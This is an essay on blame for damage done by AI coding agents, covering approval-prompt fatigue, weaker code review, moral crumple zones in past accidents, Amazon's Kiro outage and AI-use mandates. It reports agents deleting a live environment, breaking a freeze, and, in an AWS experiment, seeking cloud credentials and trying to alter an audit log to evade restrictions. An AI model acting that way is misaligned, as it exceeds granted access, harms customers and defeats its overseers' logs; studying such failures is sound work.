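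In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including destructive commands. For every type, at least 21 percent said they often approved it without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved at least one type this way, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more problems and approved more requests. Warning engineers about accidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

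An experiment that Anthropic commissioned measured how many dangerous commands people catch, which self-reports can't show. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. They caught about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

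This drop fits older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Wu and colleagues cite findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. In coding, the second effect is often called prompt fatigue or approval fatigue.

Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer with access to production. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if real engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would approve more than half.

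Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. If careful users kept manual approval for work on production systems, as Anthropic advises, those sessions would have contained more opportunities for serious harm.

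### Human review of AI-written code

Amazon's remedy after the Kiro outage was peer review, so how well colleagues check AI output also matters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI tools were writing most of their code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received a substantive human review fell from 39 to 21 percent, and approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

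The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so this measure shows no damage from lighter review. He and colleagues point out that the measure misses many defects and incidents.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People at these organisations reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with it. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for other changes. Since comments fell for both groups, reviewers may have less attention for code of any kind.

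Labelling code as AI-written seems to help only a little. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60 percent when it was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The study did not measure how many faults participants found. In the 14 coding sessions observed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security flaws in AI-written code that nobody had mentioned. One of those flaws would have let any user impersonate another. The sample is small, but the other twelve participants either did not look for security problems or were satisfied with code that contained them.

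Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be more careful when they approve commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. An employer therefore can't assume that an engineer known for thorough code reviews will catch a bad command in an approval prompt.

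### A year of prompts

Suppose Maria answers 150 prompts a day, 230 days a year, for a total of 34,500. If one in 5,000 is destructive, she will see about seven of those a year. These numbers are invented, as are the first two catch rates below. The other three rates come from Anthropic's experiment.

| Who reviews the prompts | Share caught | Missed in a year, one engineer | Missed in a year, 40 engineers |
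|---|---|---|---|
| A very careful reviewer | 90% | 0.7 | 28 |
| A tired reviewer | 30% | 4.8 | 193 |
| Paid testers, whole study | 13.6% | 6.0 | 238 |
| Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 6.6 | 262 |
| Auto mode, same study | 89% | 0.8 | 30 |

Even if Maria catches 90 percent of destructive commands, she will approve one about every 17 months. Forty engineers as careful as she is will together approve about 28 a year. Backups or narrower roles may prevent some of these commands from doing lasting harm, but a company that relies on approval prompts alone is in effect accepting that harm.

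It is reasonable to put most of the blame on the design when most competent people in Maria's place would have made the same mistake and avoiding it would have taken an unreasonable effort. A mistake being common is not enough, because a driver who speeds on a road where everybody speeds could easily have slowed down. Maria can't avoid her mistake that easily. If she spent a minute on each prompt, she would need two and a half hours a day, and would find one destructive command roughly every 33 working days. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command, so if one of those commands had been real, the tester who approved it would have been unlucky, but no more careless than most of the others.

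This doesn't excuse every tired approver. If a prompt states plainly that a command will delete live customer orders, Maria can read it in a few seconds and should stop, however many prompts came before. She has a much better excuse if the prompt shows only a file name. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, although some products also explain the risk.

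The toolmaker, not Maria, decides what the prompt displays and how often it appears by default. Her employer decides whether her approval is the only safeguard between the agent and production. Now that a toolmaker has published catch rates this low, neither the toolmaker nor her employer can reasonably treat a click as proof that somebody checked the action.

### Pharmacists and pilots

A critic could reply that routine doesn't excuse mistakes in other jobs. Pharmacists check prescriptions all day, nearly all of them correct, and pilots go through the same checklists before every flight. If they miss something important, people rightly hold them responsible.

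However, these professionals get a lot of help. A prescription states the patient, the drug and the dose, and software warns of dangerous combinations. A pharmacist can phone the doctor or refuse to hand over the medicine. One airline pilot commonly reads out a checklist while the other confirms each item. Both practise rare failures in a simulator, and rules limit how long they can work. Maria has only a line of text and a yes button. It is unfair to hold her to the same standard until she has comparable help.

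Her employer could provide some of that help. Somarouthu describes how the Kiro team's alarm-investigating agent links each claim in its reports to the query that produced it, so the engineer on duty can check the evidence. A company could also occasionally show its engineers a harmless imitation of a dangerous prompt, as in Anthropic's experiment. The engineers would practice refusing, and the company would learn how many such prompts they catch.

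### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

A simpler remedy is for the agent to ask less often. Suppose Maria's agent asked only before actions that change something. If these made up about 3 percent of its actions, as they do for the Kiro team's agent, she would see about five prompts a day. The prompts would still include all seven destructive commands, so about one in 155 would be destructive instead of one in 5,000. She could spend a minute on each and would have more reason to expect trouble. An agent that makes repairs would ask more often, but still far less than one that asks about everything. Developers seem to want something similar, since 65 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

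It can be hard to decide which actions should need approval. A program that sorts commands by their wording may let "python3 cleanup.py" through as harmless. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions is also too narrow. Engineers can rebuild a deleted environment, and Amazon did restore Cost Explorer, but the interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. A better rule would also require approval for anything that could interrupt a live service, even if the damage can be repaired.

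Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group let through about 60 percent of the excessive actions, compared with about 40 percent in the group that judged every action.

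Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Yan's experiment suggests that a prompt is a poor safeguard against an action that nobody should take. For such actions, a rule of "never" or a role without the permission is safer. The experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts made people less careful, because the two designs differed in several ways.

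### The missing review at Amazon

In the Kiro case, the reported problem was a missing second review. No second reviewer was asked, so the criticism belongs to whoever let engineers make these changes without one.

The peer review that Amazon later required may not produce informed approval of a deletion either. If colleagues approve only an engineer's access to production, they can judge whether the task justifies giving an agent that access, and they deserve criticism if they approve a role with obviously excessive permissions. But they will not have approved the deletion, because the agent will not have proposed it yet.

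## Operators blamed for failures of automation

If Maria approves a command without being able to see its danger, people may still blame her for the outage, because she was the last person who could have stopped it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, blaming the human protects the technology's reputation.

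### How it differs from scapegoating and from fair blame

Unlike a scapegoat, who can be anyone and is usually chosen deliberately, the operator in a moral crumple zone can end up with the blame without anyone planning it, because of how work is divided between people and machines. Elish's example is aviation. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while computers have taken over most of the flying. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a bad handover then causes a crash, the autopilot has met its standard, and only the pilot can be found to have failed.

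Elish offers no formal test, but her cases suggest three conditions:

- **Limited control:** the operator lacked the information, time or power to prevent the failure reliably.
- **Nominal responsibility:** a rule or job description put the operator in charge.
- **Protected reputation:** blaming the operator allows others to go on treating the technology as sound.

An operator who had enough control and ignored a clear danger deserves criticism, even if the criticism benefits the manufacturer. Many cases are mixed, because an operator can deserve some blame but receive far more than they deserve.

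Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. It displayed an error suggesting that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians delivered more. They had almost no control over the failure and nobody expected them to detect it, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem to be most at risk when they have enough control to look responsible and the press reports an accident before anyone has investigated it.

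### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of its cooling water while clearing a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the lost water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

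The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted.

In a front-page headline two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. That conclusion is odd, because the plant had a jammed valve and a missing gauge. The commission also found systemic problems and recommended better control room design. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble, but had kept the reactor running.

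Twenty years later, a journalist was still saying in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. Even if he was right, this shows only that switching off the pumps helped cause the meltdown. Whether the operators were at fault depends on what their instruments showed, and the readings were misleading.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling it, that is, flying at such a steep angle that the wings lose lift.

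The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but one of the junior pilots pulled it up. The angle eventually became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

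French investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training and crew responses, while American news outlets led with the pilots' role. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information and time to recover, but argues that years of monitoring computers had given the junior pilots little practice at flying by hand, so they were badly prepared when they had to do it.

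In 2023, a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible". The court cited the known risk of icing and inadequate pilot training, according to the aviation magazine Airways. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros, and both said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

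The verdict is compatible with the investigators' findings if the pilots' actions helped cause the crash but the companies were to blame for leaving them unprepared. It came almost 17 years after the crash, when most people had long since formed an opinion of the pilots.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

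The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary of the investigation by the NTSB, the American safety agency. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it, and relied on the driver instead. But the system was "not designed to alert the operator", according to the agency's preliminary report, quoted by Connecticut Public (2018).

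Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been watching the system's display and had not used her phones until after the crash.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It also found that Uber had:

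- switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them;
- removed the second operator who used to ride in the car;
- rarely checked what its drivers were doing, although it had the recordings;
- done too little about complacency, the loss of attention that is typical of people who monitor automation.

The agency traced these failures to an "inadequate safety culture" at the company. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) took over the charging decision because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, and in March 2019 found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. However, prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation,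 according to Newsday (2023).

Vasquez deserved some blame, because watching the road was her job and the evidence that she was watching a show is strong. But Uber gave one person a monotonous task at which people predictably fail, and seldom checked on her. It had also removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, which might have compensated for her inattention. Criminal law has its own standards of proof and fault, so each legal decision may have been correct, but only Vasquez was convicted for a failure that investigators attributed to both her and Uber. After the crash, Uber reduced its reliance on a single unsupervised driver by putting a second operator back in its cars, monitoring drivers' attention in real time and making the Volvo's braking available again.

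### Experiments on blame

Elish chose accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and their colleagues tested the idea with invented crashes. In most of these, a primary driver drove the car and a secondary driver had to intervene if the primary driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused a pedestrian's death.

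*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a 2018 preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues, found that when only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame. In the first study, a human who wrongly took over and hit a pedestrian scored 87 for blame, and a machine that did the same scored 84.

Participants blamed the human more than the machine when both made a mistake. When a machine drove towards a pedestrian and a human supervisor failed to intervene, the human's blame score was 73 and the machine's was 57. The driving machine's score rose to 68 when its supervisor was another machine, so having a human supervisor reduced the blame it received for the same action.

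Later studies repeated the test with other scenarios and samples. The table covers crashes in which both drivers made a mistake.

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Human's score minus machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas between one death and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
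| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | The same kind of articles | 2.6 |

The human got more blame in every study, but the difference was less than three points out of 100 in the largest and most representative one. Studies 4 and 5 used the same kind of material, so the smaller samples probably exaggerated the effect. Such a weak tendency could matter when the facts are unclear, but it would hardly protect a company from clear evidence against its product.

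Other results are mixed. The preprint reported no reliable difference for the dilemmas, but the published version, which analysed fewer participants, found the small difference shown in the table. The preprint also cited research from 2015 suggesting that people may blame robots more than humans for the same decision, while the published version cited research suggesting the opposite. Another 2015 study found that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same error. This is compatible with the car studies, because someone who has stopped trusting a machine may be more critical of a person who relied on it.

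Awad and Levine only conjecture that the pattern extends beyond cars. If it does, an engineer who approved an agent's deletion would resemble the supervisor who failed to intervene, and would get somewhat more blame than the agent. Lemkin, whose agent reportedly broke a freeze, would resemble a driver who was on the right course when the machine swerved. In that scenario the machine scored 84 and the human 19. But participants in the car studies rated only the drivers and, in some versions, the manufacturer. A coding agent's accident may also involve an administrator who configured the role and a manager who set the rules, and people who are told about these others might divide the blame differently.

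### Whether the AWS engineer was a moral crumple zone

Two of Elish's conditions fit Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage well. Amazon made the engineer nominally responsible by saying that users configure what Kiro can do. Calling the outage "user error" and "not AI" also protected the reputation of Amazon's own product.

Limited control is much harder to establish, because Amazon has not disclosed whether the engineer knew how broad the role was or had a narrower one available. If both were true, "user error" was a fair description, even though it also suited Amazon.

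Amazon did not name the engineer, and no punishment is known. This makes the case far less serious than that of Vasquez, who was convicted of a crime. It could still be a moral crumple zone, since headlines about Three Mile Island also blamed "human error" without naming an operator. More importantly, much of the press did not accept Amazon's explanation. Several headlines attributed the outage to AI, and some mocked the company for blaming a human. An engineer can only shield a product from criticism if the public believes the engineer was at fault, so Amazon's reply looks more like a failed attempt to create a moral crumple zone than a completed one. How colleagues and managers treated the engineer is unknown.

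### Quinn's criticism and the best answer to it

Quinn accuses Amazon of choosing to "torch its own engineers' reputations" rather than admit that its AI tool might have had a role. He also sees a double standard in how the company treats AI as the future of software development when it works but denies its involvement when something breaks. As evidence, he points to two posts Amazon published in three weeks demanding that the Financial Times correct reports linking outages to AI. AWS normally responds to an outage with a short status notice or a technical summary, and Quinn cannot recall it ever publishing such a demand over a routine failure.

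He objects to a company that defends its product more energetically than it defends its staff. His criticism does not depend on AI tools being especially dangerous, and he says he does not believe they are.

In Amazon's defence, the newspaper had made a specific claim about the cause, and a company is entitled to answer a claim it thinks is wrong. Ordinary outages seldom lead to disputed stories like this one, so the lack of earlier corrections is weaker evidence than Quinn suggests. The access mistake appears to have been real, and leaving it out would have misled customers who might have the same problem. Amazon responded to the outage with peer review and training, and nothing public suggests that it simply disciplined the engineer.

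This is a better answer to the charge that Amazon sacrificed an employee than to the charge of a double standard. A company can consistently praise a tool for its successes and blame a user for a failure only if it applies the same test to both. When Kiro succeeds, an engineer has also chosen the task and granted the access. If Amazon credits Kiro's own choices then, it should also consider them when Kiro reportedly chooses to delete a live environment.

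### Blaming the machine to protect people

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame an AI system for a human decision. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability. For example, a New York Times headline attributed the Therac-25 overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", which was fair to the technicians but left out the programmers and executives behind the machine. Nissenbaum used the case to show that when many people are involved, it is hard to identify those responsible.

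Suppose Priya, the manager at the online shop, tells customers that "a rogue AI" deleted their orders. The agent did send the command. But Priya had let engineers run agents with the engineers' own permissions, and she may have turned down a request for a separate test environment because it cost too much. The shop had hardly any controls, yet "rogue" suggests that the agent escaped reasonable ones. An agent is easy to blame because it can't be fired and will often apologize when asked. Before accepting this explanation, customers should ask which controls the agent got past and who decided they were enough.

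Awad and Levine worry that drivers may learn to shift blame to the machine, for example by not correcting its mistakes. Their results suggest that this would work badly for supervisors, since the human who failed to intervene still received a blame score of 73. It might work for someone who gives up supervising altogether. When a fully automated car hit a pedestrian, the person inside scored only 33, while the machine scored 76. After an accident, a company therefore has an incentive to describe its agent as fully autonomous, even if an employee was supposed to be watching it.

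Whom a company is tempted to blame depends on its position. A toolmaker loses sales if its agent looks dangerous, so it has a reason to blame the user. A business that uses someone else's agent has more reason to blame the agent, as Crane did when he criticised Cursor and Railway and listed no mistake by PocketOS. In the Kiro case, Amazon both made the tool and employed the user, so either explanation would have left some part of the company at fault, and it chose the one that protected the product.

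## Employers that require the use of AI tools

In November 2025, a few weeks before the Kiro outage, Amazon told its engineers in a memo that Kiro was now its "recommended AI-native development tool", according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). The engineer whose "user error" Amazon later blamed was therefore using the tool that Amazon had recommended. Whether it is fair to blame an employee for damage done with a tool the company promoted depends on what the company required.

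### Four kinds of mandate

He and colleagues use the word "mandate" for any commitment from the top of a company to raising productivity with AI, from a stated expectation to enforced adoption. A mandate can take at least four forms:

- a required tool, where staff who want an AI tool must use a particular product;
- a usage target, such as a share of staff who should use AI every week;
- a link to performance review, where using AI affects ratings or promotion;
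- an output target so high that staff can reach it only with AI.

In a November memo, Amazon said it would keep supporting existing tools but did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools". It had marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" the month before. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* adds that teams needed formal approval to use outside AI tools for production code. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that Amazon later gave in to staff demand and opened access to Codex and Claude.

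TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon has a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and attributes this to the Financial Times' sources. Bansal's Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (2026) reports that managers can see on a dashboard which AI tools their staff use and how often. It says some managers aimed to have at least 80 percent of their team using AI every week, and one engineer said that her team's principal engineer checked the figures daily.

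Staff in Amazon's supply chain technology team had to answer a performance review question about how they had used AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*. People Matters describes an internal document in which Amazon expects most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold.

An Amazon spokesperson told Bansal, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools", and said that the company does not instruct managers to consider AI use when they evaluate staff. Both statements can be literally true if individual managers and departments set the goals and wrote the questions. But an engineer whose boss checks a usage dashboard every day will feel pressure whether or not head office ordered it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon told employees their AI usage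 would not count in performance reviews, and that several still worried that managers were watching it.

Other companies have been more open about their demands. A study by He and colleagues cites press reports on Shopify, which makes software for online shops, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company they studied is anonymous.

| Company | Terms | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
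| Shopify, April 2025 | Effective AI use is "a fundamental expectation" of every employee | Teams that want more staff must first show that AI cannot do the job |
| Coinbase, by August 2025 | Engineers must adopt AI coding tools | Dismissal |
| Anonymous software company, June 2025 | Double the merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months | None reported; 113 of 564 developers in the main sample never adopted AI |
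| Amazon, 2025–26 | Kiro preferred; 80 percent weekly use | Disputed; some staff fear for their promotion |

A Coinbase engineer who distrusted the tools had to use them or lose their job. At the anonymous company, a developer could apparently work without AI but still had the same output target as everyone else.

### What happened to code review under an output target

The anonymous company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. He et al. found that output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

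Over the study period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 1,000 pull requests the company produced before the mandate, it produced about 3,100 by the end of the period. On that scale, the number that people reviewed rose from about 890 to 2,110, and the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold, from about 110 to 990.

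The study found no sign of a sudden rise in defects, though it did not measure incidents. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change. The study cannot separate the mandate's effect from that of other changes in the same months, because the mandate applied to all developers from the same day. Review might have declined even without a mandate, as developers adopted AI on their own.

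The company in the study measured success against its target by counting merged pull requests. The count doubled, but it did not reflect that fewer people were checking them. Roytburg cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amazon had a similar problem with KiroRank, a leaderboard of employees' AI use. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it after management said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon has since closed the leaderboard and described it as an informal project by employees, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*.

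*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that 42 percent of surveyed developers said they felt pressure to speed up reviews more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13 percent said they felt it less often. A developer interviewed separately for the study complained that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and that the time for code review is "not factored into anything". AI reviewers don't seem to solve the problem, since developers who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up.

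### Whether a mandate makes the employer responsible

The argument for holding the employer responsible has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The employer chose the tool.
2. The employer set the pace.
3. The employer controlled the safeguards.
4. The mandate left the engineer less free to refuse.
5. The employer therefore bears more of the responsibility for the damage, and the engineer bears less.

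*Level Up!* and the study of the anonymous company support the second premise in general. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) supports the argument more broadly, finding that company policies, including mandates to "use AI weekly", influence how much control engineers have before they type their first prompt, and that time pressure leads them to automate more. Each premise still needs checking against the particular accident.

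Amazon promoted Kiro, but the memo only recommended it and left existing tools in place, so the engineer may have had an alternative. The choice of tool also matters only if it made the outage more likely. If another agent with the same role would have been just as likely to delete the environment, the mistake was giving any agent that role.

The second premise may not apply to the Kiro outage, because nobody has reported that the engineer in December was working to a deadline. Amazon employees have, however, described growing pressure. One told the Financial Times that "Day to day it just feels untenable", as PC Gamer reports, and another said her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools", according to eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms*.

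The third premise is the strongest, and it holds even without a mandate. Amazon would still have had to answer for an overly broad role and a missing review if the engineer had chosen Kiro freely. A mandate makes these failures worse, because a company that wants 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week knows that many agents will soon run with its engineers' permissions. It therefore has strong reason to check those permissions first.

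The fourth premise is often weaker than it sounds. An engineer can meet a weekly usage target by asking an AI assistant to explain an error message, and such a target doesn't require giving an agent access to production without review. Some Amazon staff reportedly ran an AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their usage scores, which wasted money but was much safer than letting an agent repair a live system. A company-wide target of 80 percent also allows one developer in five to use no AI in a given week.

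An output target is harder to meet without causing harm than a usage target, because it affects every task and time spent on checking leaves less time to meet it. The mandate is a poor excuse for letting an agent change production unsupervised if the Kiro engineer only had to meet a usage target, but a much better one if the engineer had to do twice the work in the same hours.

Even when all four premises are true, the engineer may still bear some responsibility. If a haulage company sets a schedule that drivers can meet only by skipping rest breaks, the company is to blame for the schedule, but a driver who knows he is falling asleep should still stop.

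### A skipped check and a missing hour

Suppose the online shop has bought a tool that tests database changes on a copy and lists everything they would delete. Priya, the manager, wants everyone to use AI weekly. Maria has a free afternoon to reorganise the order database with her agent. The test would take 15 minutes, but she skips it to leave early, and the agent's script deletes live orders. The usage target has nothing to do with her decision. She had a good way to check the script and enough time to use it, so she deserves much of the blame.

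Her colleague Omar has a larger database, so the rehearsal takes two hours. At eleven o'clock Priya tells him to have the change live by noon. He warns her that this leaves no time for a rehearsal, and she tells him to go ahead. If the script then deletes live orders, Priya deserves most of the blame because she decided to skip the rehearsal.

Small changes to these stories would change who is to blame. If Omar had said nothing, Priya might not have known she was asking him to skip anything, and he would share the blame. If he had seen a line in the script that plainly deleted live orders, the deadline would not excuse him for running it. If Priya had known for months that engineers skipped the rehearsal, and had praised the fastest of them, she would share the blame for Maria's accident too.

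Most real cases probably fall between these two. Nobody forbids the check, but a quota makes it expensive. Suppose an engineer finishes five changes in a 35-hour week, spending six hours writing each one and one hour checking it. A target of ten changes leaves 3.5 hours for each:

time to check = 3.5 hours − time to write

If AI cuts the writing time to 2.5 hours, the engineer can still check each change for an hour. If it only halves the writing time, half an hour is left for checking. If it cuts the writing time by a third, writing alone takes four hours, and the engineer cannot reach the target even without checking anything.

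An output target that is fair to one engineer can be impossible for another. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was about 12 percent and could have been due to chance. If an employer requires every engineer to double their output, those who maintain old systems are under the most pressure to cut back on checks, and customers may well depend most on those systems.

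### What an employer should provide first

An employer can reasonably require staff to use AI tools, just as it can require them to use a particular accounting program. But it should give them the means to use the tools safely before holding them responsible for what happens.

Training is the most obvious of these. One developer in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) said their company had encouraged everyone to use AI but "has never offered any training on how to do it". At Amazon, according to Bansal, most AI training videos are optional. One employee said the sessions he attended focused on building things as quickly as possible, and in several the instructor said you could just ask the AI to check its own work. Amazon says it also offers structured training and encourages staff to "learn-as-you-work". Learning this way is sensible on a test system, but not with a role that has permission to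 delete a live system.

Narrow default roles matter even more, because they protect customers even when engineers ignore the training. At AWS's re:Invent 2026 conference, Neha Rungta, a director of applied science, described an experiment in which an agent tried to get around restrictions to finish a task. According to MarketBeat, the agent looked for cloud credentials and tried to alter an audit log, but the boundaries blocked both attempts. An employer that can set such boundaries should not leave each engineer to work out a safe role alone.

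Staff also need time to learn the tools and review their output. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) describes a "productivity pressure paradox", in which employers who expect quick gains from AI leave developers no time to learn the skills needed to achieve those gains. Martin Beeby, an AWS developer advocate, said at re:Invent that AWS teams that changed their working habits slowed down at first and later reached a median fourfold improvement, though he gave few details of the study. A manager who enforces an output target during the slow phase gives engineers a reason to meet it by checking less.

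Someone has to make time for code review. In *Level Up!*, 31 percent of developers said their organisation had assigned more people or hours to it. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any output target. In an analysis of 164,000 workers cited by Fortune (2026), time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9 percent after the workers adopted AI tools, so employers can't assume that AI will free up time for careful review.

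Finally, engineers need a right to refuse, though not necessarily a right to avoid AI altogether. They should be able to say that an agent should not do a particular job, or that a change needs another day, without being penalized at their next review. Treadwell came close to offering this when he told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", as the Miami Herald reports. But that promise means little if a promotion form has a section on how the candidate has used AI and nowhere to record the times they were right not to.

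Beeby also described what AWS calls "frontier engineering", in which developers design the environment where agents build software and remain responsible for the results. That wording comes from MarketBeat's machine-written paraphrase and may not be Beeby's. Holding developers responsible for the results is reasonable as a rule for daily work, and the engineers in *From Junior to Senior* likewise agreed that AI-generated code is still your own code. It is also fair as a rule for assigning blame if developers do design the environment, including the agent's role and the checks on its work. But if an administrator configures the role and a manager decides how much time there is for review, the developer is answering for an environment that other people designed.

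## What the law says about who is liable

Who has to pay for an outage depends on contracts, the kind of loss and whose acts a company is legally responsible for. Publicly blaming an engineer or an agent does not settle the question. The rules vary between countries and American states.

Suppose this time the accident happens at the online shop's cloud provider. An engineer there runs a coding agent that another company built, the agent deletes a live environment, and the shop cannot take orders for 13 hours. This could lead to three legal claims.

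| Claim | What mostly decides it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Shop against provider | The provider's customer contract | A credit on the bill |
| Provider against toolmaker | The toolmaker's terms | Little or nothing, unless the provider negotiated better terms |
| Provider against engineer | Employment law | No lawsuit, though perhaps discipline |

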